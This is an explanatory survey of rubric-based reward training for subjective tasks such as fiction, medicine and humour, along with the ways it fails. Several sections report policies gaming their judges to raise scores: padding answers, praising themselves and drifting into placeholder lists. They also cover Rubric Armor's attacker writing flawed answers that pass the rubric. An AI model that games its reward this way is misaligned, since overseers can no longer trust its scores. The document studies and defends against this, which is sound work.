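Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded adding things much more than avoiding faults. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact, disclaimer or format. Only 8.6% was on criteria about correctness or things to leave out. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria for including something, but no more of those about correctness or omission. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

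The second comparison is also not fully "rubric-free". Its judges were given definitions of the five qualities, including conciseness, and were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some of the disagreement therefore reflects different priorities. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way, because a medical answer with more false claims is worse under almost any priorities.

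The conflict was much smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and about 22% of the weight concerns correctness or things to avoid. The rubric-free judges preferred the original policy on 57% of prompts without ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This is consistent with the explanation, though HealthBench also differs in its prompts.

Story rubrics could easily have the same imbalance. It is easy to ask for a vivid setting, distinct voices and a surprising turn, but much harder to list every way a story can be overdone. A policy could then raise its score by adding another simile or twist.

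### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary training run, a judge may have many biases at once, and nobody knows which one the policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a bias themselves. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as praise for the answer itself. The reward is

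$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. If *R* rises while the clean score stalls or falls, the policy is chasing the bonus.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on HealthBench. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the bonus was 0.5. They dated the start of hacking to the step by which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

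| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction following | Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | no hacking | step 68 |
| A particular format | step 301 | no hacking |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

A judge's bias does not always lead to hacking, because the policy has to produce the feature the judge favors before training can reward it. Wang and colleagues think hacking did not occur in the two exceptions because the features were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have led to it.

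The features that appeared early were also the ones associated with good answers at the start of training. By contrast, the odds that an answer praised itself in the first 60 steps were about half as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, so learning to do the task well would have discouraged self-praise at first. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when Wang and colleagues varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 in a selection of settings.

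Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. The format bias was the exception, probably because the format was hard to produce. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The self-praise bias took longest to appear but did the most damage. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3, the untrained model 31.7, and the policy trained with the self-praise bonus 23.7. On HealthBench, the scores were 47.4, 42.8 and 36.1, in the same order. The other two hacked policies in health still scored slightly above the untrained model. A policy can therefore exploit its judge while improving overall, and a developer who looked only for an overall decline would miss the exploitation.

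Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches the training logs for hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean score or the added bonus. The best version was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, failed to detect hacking in three of the six. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

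These experiments depend on treating the clean score as true quality. The judge that gives this score presumably has its own biases, but they can't explain why different bonuses produced different habits in otherwise identical runs. The bonuses were large and simple, so natural biases may take longer to cause problems and be harder to notice.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy may exploit a criterion because the judge rewards it at every step. One response is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. Within a step, all answers to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria. Otherwise, GRPO might favour a story only because its criteria were easier.

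Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the models on a separate benchmark for each domain (HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science). Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

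The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score but reduced the later decline. In science, the model without dropout lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, and the model with 50% dropout lost 16.4. Stopping at the peak would have worked much better than either. But the peak is hard to recognize when it arrives, and the stronger judge that revealed it costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

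The medical results are less certain than the science results. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting once, but they trained the medium-sized medical model twice with 50% dropout. Its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run improved, by 3 points. In science, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 7.0 points across the three model sizes.

Dropping criteria independently also works poorly when several reward the same thing. Suppose three criteria reward a tidy summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped. All three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, so the policy still earns something for the summary the other 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similarly worded criteria and dropped each group as a unit. They report a further gain in all six combinations of domain and model size, but run-to-run variation matters here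 too. For the medium-sized medical model, they compare the later run of each method, where group dropout leads by 2.8 points. In the earlier runs, it trails by 1.1 points.

Some of the decline was obvious without a trusted judge. Late in training without dropout, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

### Hacking or a difference of taste?

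Detecting less obvious failures does require a trusted score. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the training judge with a panel, Wang and colleagues compare it with a clean judge, and Yang and colleagues compare it with a stronger judge. There is some reason to trust such references in medicine and science. For instance, when all three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected a criterion, their verdict matched human experts' marks about as well as the best single judge did.

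Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one judge's score rises while the other's falls, since it would only shift the whole curve up or down. That is true of a judge that is equally generous or harsh to every answer, but the effect of a difference in taste depends on what the policy writes.

Suppose the training judge gives a story about a boat 7 out of 10 if it states its moral and 6 if it doesn't, and the reference judge does the reverse. Training then makes the policy state the moral more often.

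| Stories that state a moral | Training judge's average | Reference judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 6.1 |

These scores would diverge the same way if the policy were exploiting errors in the training judge, but here both judges read every story correctly and applied their standards consistently. If half the readers share the first judge's taste and half share the second's, neither curve shows the stories' true quality. If the judges swapped roles, the policy would appear to be exploiting the other judge's taste instead.

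The formula at the start of this section has the same problem, because it assumes that each answer has one true quality. When readers are divided, Δ has a different sign for each group. A training step that improves the stories for one group can make them worse for the other.

This is an inference from studies of more factual tasks. Mahmoud, Wang, Yang and their colleagues did not train policies on fiction, and their results don't show how often a gap between judges would reflect taste. Readers of any taste can recognise the fault if the judge credits a story for a quarrel that never happens, or if the policy adds praise for its own story. But if the policy's endings become more explicit and two judges disagree about whether that is an improvement, a developer can't call the change hacking without deciding whose taste the judge was supposed to represent.

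### Training on fiction

Earlier uses of rubrics as rewards outside factual domains had similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) applied the method to open-ended tasks, including the humanities. Wang and colleagues cite it among several projects that reported policies exploiting their judges, for example through length, self-praise or a flattering tone.

Motwani and colleagues provide more direct evidence about fiction, including a test with human readers. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, using a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge, on the premise that a model can recognise a better story more easily than it can write one. When the untrained model chose the best of several of its own stories, GPT-5.2 preferred that story to a typical single attempt.

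Their method changes the usual rubric reward in two ways. The judge compares stories in pairs, one criterion at a time, instead of giving each story a score. The developers also add a new criterion every 100 steps instead of using them all from the start. The newest criterion gets half of the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are ¼, ¼ and ½.

They chose 100 training steps after experiments in which the judge rewarded policies for a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality, as a model judged it, peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

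A full rubric that never changed produced a similar result. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve. The policy's writing also became more repetitive, and some stories contained stray fragments of other languages, which are signs of hacking that readers can recognize whatever their taste.

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained policy to the untrained model on FictionBench, a set of fiction prompts.

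| Training method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Full rubric, each story scored separately | 57.5% |
| The same, with criteria dropped at random | 65.7% |
| Full rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, each story scored separately | 55.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each test used 40 pairs of stories from 20 prompts, and GPT-5.2 judged every pair seven times. Repeated judgments of the same pair add little new information, so a win rate could easily be off by 7 points. The gap between the full method and the fixed rubric is better supported. Across five training runs of each, the full method reached about 75%, while the fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%.

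One of the few tests of that idea on fiction used random dropout, and the results were mixed. Dropout raised the win rate on FictionBench by about 8 points but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another set of creative-writing prompts.

Comparing responses in pairs seems to matter more in fiction than in medicine. When the judge scored each story separately, the full method's win rate on FictionBench fell by 18 points. On HealthBench, the same change only reduced the improvement over the untrained model from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a criterion like listing every side effect is easy to score one answer at a time, while the clarity of a story's plot is easier to judge next to another story.

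Three professional annotators then compared stories by the trained and untrained models, judging 500 pairs each. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If they rated the same pairs, any two of them agreed about 81% of the time, compared with the 58% expected by chance if each preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time.

People confirmed that training improved the stories, even though the judge was a copy of the model being trained. But they compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the claim that this method beats training on a fixed rubric relies on model judges' evaluations.

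On the other set of prompts, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus all preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in most pairs, but they disagreed when they scored the stories against a rubric. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek scored the trained model's stories higher on average, by 5 and 7 points out of 100, while Claude scored them slightly lower, at 40.0 compared with 40.8 for the untrained model's.

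The annotators may also have agreed so often partly because training started from a model with only 4 billion parameters. A model that small makes many mistakes that most readers would want corrected, such as muddled plots and flat characters. Annotators might agree less if the same method were applied to a model that already writes competent stories, where the remaining choices are about how much to leave unsaid.

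## Where is rubric-based judging expected to fail, and what can replace it?

Rubrics are most useful while a policy still makes mistakes that nearly every reader would want corrected. The table lists four kinds of task where rubrics are more likely to mislead. "Shown" means that experiments have measured the problem, "indicated" means that related experiments suggest it, and "only argued" means that it is supported only by reasoning.

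| Why a rubric should fail | Example | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The value lies in originality | A joke or a poem | Indicated for humour, only argued for poetry |
| Groups hold different standards | A reply about gender roles | Shown for human ratings, indicated for rubrics |
| The effect comes later, or only the recipient feels it | A message to someone in mourning | Only argued |
| The work is better than the judge can recognise | A story with an unreliable narrator | Only argued |

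### Originality

A rubric can include a device that makes a poem feel original, but the device loses its effect as the policy repeats it. Suppose one criterion is that the last line contain an unexpected image. If a moth circling a lamp meets the criterion, training makes such endings more common. The judge scores each poem separately, so it keeps giving the mark, while a reader who has seen ten of the poems can predict the moth. Once every poem in a GRPO group ends this way, they all score the same on that criterion, so it can't push the policy towards a different image. Showing the judge some of the policy's earlier poems might help, though the policy could then rotate between a few stock images.

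The judge in *HumorRank* (2026) compares two jokes and names their comic devices from a fixed list. In *HumorGen* (2026), a judge found incongruity in 85.2% of winning jokes and a well-placed punchline in 96.1%. Training on a rubric of these features would favour jokes that have them, but plenty of unfunny jokes also have an incongruity and end on the punchline.

*HumorGen* also compared a judge with three human evaluators, who each chose between the jokes in 60 pairs. In most pairs, neither joke was clearly worse. The evaluators agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, and the judge matched their consensus on 58.3%, or 35 pairs. The paper describes this as well above chance. That is right if a tie was also a possible answer, but if everyone had to pick a joke, a judge could easily match that many by guessing.

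Better evidence comes from Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), people and language models rated answers for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy and overall funniness. For answers written by people, the models' ratings correlated only weakly with the human ratings. The models also gave high ratings to answers unrelated to the prompt, which people consistently found unfunny, and a difference in taste can't easily explain that gap.

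Neither study compared the same judge with and without a list of criteria, so the studies show that models judge humour poorly but not that rubrics are the cause. There is even less evidence for poetry, since WritingPreferenceBench has only about 25 English poetry pairs.

### Groups with different standards

Suppose a user asks whether the mother of a small child should go back to work, and the rubric requires a respectful answer. Some readers will find a neutral reply respectful and others will find it evasive, but the judge applies one standard for all of them.

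Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured such differences. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. (These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

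The differences carried over into training. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so the difference in emotional awareness may partly reflect which group's standard is closer to GPT-4o-mini's.

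A separate rubric for each group would only partly solve the problem. Agreement on toxicity was low even within groups (alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so a rubric for conservatives would still misjudge what many conservatives think. Ali and colleagues trained on ratings, not rubrics, but the workshops on pictures of guide canes, described earlier, suggest that rubrics have the same problem. In those workshops, a dispute within the community disappeared once GPT-4o wrote one side into a criterion.

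### Effects that the judge can't see

A message to someone whose father has died succeeds if it comforts them, perhaps weeks later. A judge can only check features of the text, such as whether it acknowledges the loss or avoids giving advice. These features may correlate with comfort in messages that people write, but a policy can learn to produce all of them in a message that feels impersonal.

For some tasks, researchers can measure the real effect. A charity can send two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen donors, count the donations, and check whether the rubric favoured the version that raised more. The effect is much harder to measure when the task is to comfort someone or hold a conversation that resembles therapy. GRPO needs scores for several replies to the same prompt, but a grieving person can receive only one of them, and how she feels a month later also depends on everything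 else that happens to her.

### Work beyond the judge

Suppose the older brother narrates the boat story and insists that he never cared about the boat, while small details show that he did. A judge that misses the irony may mark "the narrator's feelings are consistent" as not met. Training on that judgment would then remove the irony, which is the story's best quality.

Even a judge that makes no such mistake stops being useful if it can't tell good stories from excellent ones, because its scores for them then differ mostly because of noise. The fiction experiment in the previous section assumed that judging a story is easier than writing one. That seems to have held for a small model, but it may not hold for a policy that is about as skilled at writing stories as its judge is at evaluating them.

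### Where rubrics should still work

Rubrics should work for the parts of a subjective task that have checkable answers. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a rubric for an email declining a meeting, with points for declining, proposing another time, using a greeting and sign-off, and avoiding insults. It contrasts this with a rubric that gives 10 points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". The email rubric can't reward grace or warmth, but it will reliably reject an email that doesn't decline the meeting.

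Some evidence supports this difference. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted 2,793 judgments by the wording of the criterion. Disagreement was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations, and 21.5% for criteria about whether an answer mentioned something. Disagreement was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria with numerical thresholds, which is surprising because these are so easy to check. But that figure is based on only 30 judgments.

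*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) proposes a stricter way to choose criteria. It separates hard rules, which an answer must not break, from principles, which an answer can satisfy to a degree. The model writing the rubric should keep a criterion only if very different good answers could meet it, so that the rubric describes what all acceptable answers have in common. For the boat story, this might leave "the brothers sell the boat" and little else. A judge can use such a rubric to reject bad stories, but not to choose between good ones.

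A rubric is also suitable for checking gross faults, such as stray fragments of another language or a story that never mentions the brothers. The Oogiri result is a reason to test whether the actual judge catches such faults, since the models in that study missed irrelevance, which is a gross fault.

A rubric can also work for matters of taste when only one person's taste counts. If a magazine editor wants 800 words, the present tense and no stated moral, it doesn't matter that other readers would like a moral. She can mark 50 stories herself and see whether the judge agrees with her.

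### Comparing stories in pairs

When readers disagree, the judge can compare stories in pairs instead of giving absolute scores, so there is no need to define what a 7 out of 10 means.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found that a model predicted preferences much more accurately when it read both answers together. Their data are 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where users choose between answers from two chatbots, and cover only creative or everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which answer fits a stated preference. It was right 95.6% of the time on new topics when it read both answers together, but 71.1% of the time when it scored each separately. They point out that a preference for detailed answers is hard to turn into an absolute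 score, because an answer is only detailed in comparison with another.

This fits the result for fiction in the previous section, where scoring stories separately made a policy 18 points worse. But comparisons take more compute. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so a judge that compares each pair in both orders has to make 56 comparisons instead of giving eight scores.

Judging by comparison also still requires a human preference to match. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the LMArena pairs and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. A rater with no real preference between two stories must still pick one or call a tie. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should first establish whether such choices express preferences, for instance by checking whether a person's choices are consistent.

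Even firm preferences may not produce a ranking. Suppose three readers compare a quiet, a funny and a tragic version of the boat story.

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Quiet | Funny | Tragic |
| B | Funny | Tragic | Quiet |
| C | Tragic | Quiet | Funny |

Suppose three readers compare a quiet story, a funny one and a tragic one. Two prefer quiet to funny, two prefer funny to tragic, and two prefer tragic to quiet. A judge that matched the majority on every pair would give each story one win and one loss. All three stories would earn the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them, even though the judge made no mistakes.

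### Learning the rubric from preferences

Where a reliable preference exists, a model can learn which criteria predict it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present a method called Rubric-ARM that trains a rubric writer and a judge together. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B and first learn the basic format from synthetic examples. The training then works as follows:

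1. The rubric writer reads a prompt and writes criteria.
2. The judge reads the prompt, the criteria and two answers, and picks one.
3. If the pick matches the recorded preference, the model in training earns a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The judge can also earn a reward for addressing every criterion.
4. The judge trains first, with the rubrics held fixed. The rubric writer then trains with the judge held fixed, and the two continue to alternate.

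The order of training matters because a poor judge can pick the wrong answer even with a good rubric, which makes it hard to tell which rubrics are good. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 74.8% to 72.4%.

On WritingPreferenceBench, Rubric-ARM reached 63.2%. Xu and colleagues report 60.3% for an earlier method that trained the two parts separately, and 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. But the paper that introduced the benchmark reports 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese for a model of the same name as the latter. If those figures are right, Rubric-ARM is well behind the best model. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or versions, but until someone explains the gap, the claim that Rubric-ARM leads on this benchmark is doubtful.

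The effect on writing was small. After several rounds of training on Rubric-ARM's verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 37.4 to 39.3. The earlier method and the original method of Gunjal and colleagues both reached 38.8. On the creative tasks in another benchmark, WildBench, the score rose from 50.1 to 57.3, but the earlier method reached 57.0, so most of that improvement doesn't depend on training the rubric writer and judge together.

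Rubric-ARM is also limited by its data. The reward depends only on matching the recorded choice, so the rubric writer can succeed with any criterion that predicts that choice. If longer stories usually win, criteria that favour length will earn rewards. If 70% of readers prefer quiet endings, the rubric writer learns the majority's taste.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for a rubric's loopholes before a policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without preference data. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer model approves. The process repeats for up to seven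 rounds.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, safety and chat.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy |
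| --- | --- |
| A single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.1% |
| The attacker describes defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| The attacker writes an answer without a deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| The best competing method | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Writing an actual bad answer matters, perhaps because a model working only from hypothetical defects adds criteria that penalise good answers. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one group of tests), so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics. When used to train three small policies, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

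Rubric-ARM's rubrics averaged 68.5% in this test, below the single prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rubric-ARM, because the test used its rubric writer without the judge it trained with, and that rubric writer is a much smaller model than Gemini. Rubric-ARM and RubricArmor were nearly equal, at 68.1% and 68.5%, on the chat pairs from one benchmark, which is probably the set of the nine that comes closest to testing taste.

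None of the nine sets contains creative writing, and the method depends on the quality judge's idea of a defect. Suppose the attacker writes a boat story in which the brothers never mention their father. If the quality judge considers this a failure to develop the characters, the repair adds a criterion against it, and the policy never learns to write the story that way. The attacker, quality judge and reviewer are all the same Gemini model, so a taste they share could enter the rubric without being flagged. For fiction, the method seems safest when the attacker looks only for faults that don't depend on taste, such as self-praise or a list of the required features in place of a story.

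### Asking the user what she wants

Jia and colleagues instead stop looking for a single standard. They first tested seven reward models on the LMArena comparisons without giving them any information about the user. The models' accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 68.7%, compared with 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness. Jia and colleagues conclude that preferences on subjective tasks split about 70:30.

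That ratio is an inference, because only one user judged each pair. If 70% of users shared the majority view on every pair, then by the formula for the agreement ceiling, the best reward model would have to match the majority 97% of the time to score 68.7%. An 80:20 split and a model that matches the majority 81% of the time would give the same score, so the data can't distinguish disagreement among users from errors by the model.

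To represent individual preferences, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour the first answer in each pair and criteria that would favour the second. Each pair then became two training examples, one in which the first answer is correct and one in which the second is. For instance, the detailed answer is correct for a user who wants depth, and the short one for a user who wants something quick to read. They trained what they call customisable reward models on these examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on new topics.

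| Model | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the rejected answer | As before, with some criteria replaced by opposing ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Customisable model, 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini did worse when the criteria favoured the answer the user had rejected. Jia and colleagues suggest that these models have learned popular taste and revert to it even when told to apply a different one. The magazine editor should therefore test her judge on stories that she dislikes but most readers would like.

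The high accuracies are less impressive than they look because no user stated these criteria. GPT-4o guessed them from the same two answers that the models then chose between, so a criterion such as "prefers a detailed analysis" may just describe the longer answer. The customisable models also trained on criteria and replacements made in the same way. The test shows that a model can match a description to an answer, but people may not describe their own taste accurately. For example, a reader may ask for subtle endings but still choose a story that ends with an explicit moral.

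The researchers then used the 4-billion-parameter model to build a leaderboard that users can rearrange. Twelve language models answered 522 everyday prompts, and the reward model compared their answers with those of a baseline. For in-depth analysis, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. For concise answers, their places were reversed. The two full rankings were in nearly opposite order, with a Kendall's tau of −0.83.

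Conditioning the reward on a user's criteria changes what it measures. Suppose 70% of readers want a quiet boat story and 30% want a stated moral. A reward for general quality pushes the policy towards the quiet version for everyone, which disappoints the other 30%. A reward for meeting each reader's wishes could satisfy them all, provided that the policy also receives those wishes as input. If only the judge receives them, the same story earns opposite rewards and nothing in the policy's input explains the difference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related problem from early experiments, in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences made reward models rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Stating the preference first helped to avoid this.

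The drawbacks of this change have been argued but not yet tested, since Jia and colleagues leave training a policy with these models to future work. If a user asks for encouraging feedback on her draft, a judge that follows her wishes exactly will reward flattery. A reader who asks for plot twists will get more of them and may never see the quiet story that would have changed her mind. There is also no longer a common standard for judging whether one policy writes better than another. The leaderboard can show which model is more concise, but the user has to decide whether that makes it better.

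### Giving less reward where raters split

A developer who wants to keep a common standard could instead give no reward, or a weaker one, when raters disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried this in medicine and science, using disagreement between two judge models rather than between people. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a chosen share of the scale, the answer receives its group's average reward. This makes its advantage in GRPO zero, so it has no direct effect on the policy. With a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer rated 3 and 4 would keep its own reward, but one rated 2 and 4 would receive the average.

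In medicine, averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 0.307. Ignoring the 5% of answers with the largest disagreement between the two judges raised the score to 0.347, slightly above the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. A different pair of judges reached 0.364 when the method also gave more weight to the more confident judge. In science, the best version of the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

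Tests of other thresholds, on a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, make the medical result less certain.

| Threshold | Answers ignored | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that 0.30 is the best compromise between unreliable rewards and too few rewards. But ignoring only 2% of answers lowered the score by 0.041, about as much as the gain from 0.307 to 0.347. It seems unlikely that so few answers would matter so much, so some of these differences probably come from chance variation between training runs. They also warn that the method can discard cases where one judge correctly notices a danger that the other misses.

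Ali and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained models on the toxicity ratings described above and compared several ways of handling disagreement among the human raters.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Using only unanimous answers worked worst, likely in part because few were left after raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers. Keeping all ratings also provides more training examples than keeping one per answer. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of disagreement from the value of more data, but it does show that strict abstention can make results worse. It also concerns toxicity, where less is better, and no equivalent rule defines a better ending for a story.

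A milder option is to reduce the weight of contested items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) bases the weight on 1 minus the entropy of the votes, after giving more say to reliable raters. If a share *p* of these votes favours one answer, and we measure entropy in bits, the weight is

$$s = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.53 for a 90:10 split, 0.12 for 70:30 and 0 for 50:50. If most questions of taste split readers 70:30, each would count about an eighth as much as a question on which everyone agrees, and the policy would mostly learn about the unanimous questions.

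Developers can also train on the vote shares, often called soft labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this and discards only exact ties. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

Ignoring split votes does not always mean staying neutral. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers data in which one reader of each type compares every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be how much readers of type *u* prefer story A to story B, and suppose that they choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta_u})$, a standard assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Then

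$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

The unanimous votes alone therefore reveal the sum of everyone's preferences. If one type of reader strongly prefers the quiet story ($\Delta = 2$) and another mildly prefers the moral ($\Delta = -1$), unanimous votes favour the quiet story by $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. A policy trained on them still learns to write the quiet version, because the first type's preference is stronger. The paper proves that, with more than three types of reader, any method that reliably finds the best policy under these assumptions must discard the split votes. But unanimous votes become rarer as the number of reader types grows. With ten types who each choose A 70% of the time, fewer than 3% of votes are unanimous.

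Dropping a contested criterion from a rubric can also favour one side of the disagreement. In the first section's example, the story scored 0.7 or 1.0, depending on which reader judged the voices, and a rival story with clichés scored 0.8. Without the voice criterion, the first story scores 7/7, or 1.0, and the rival scores 5/7, or 0.71. Training then favours the first story, as it would if the judge had agreed with the reader who heard distinct voices.
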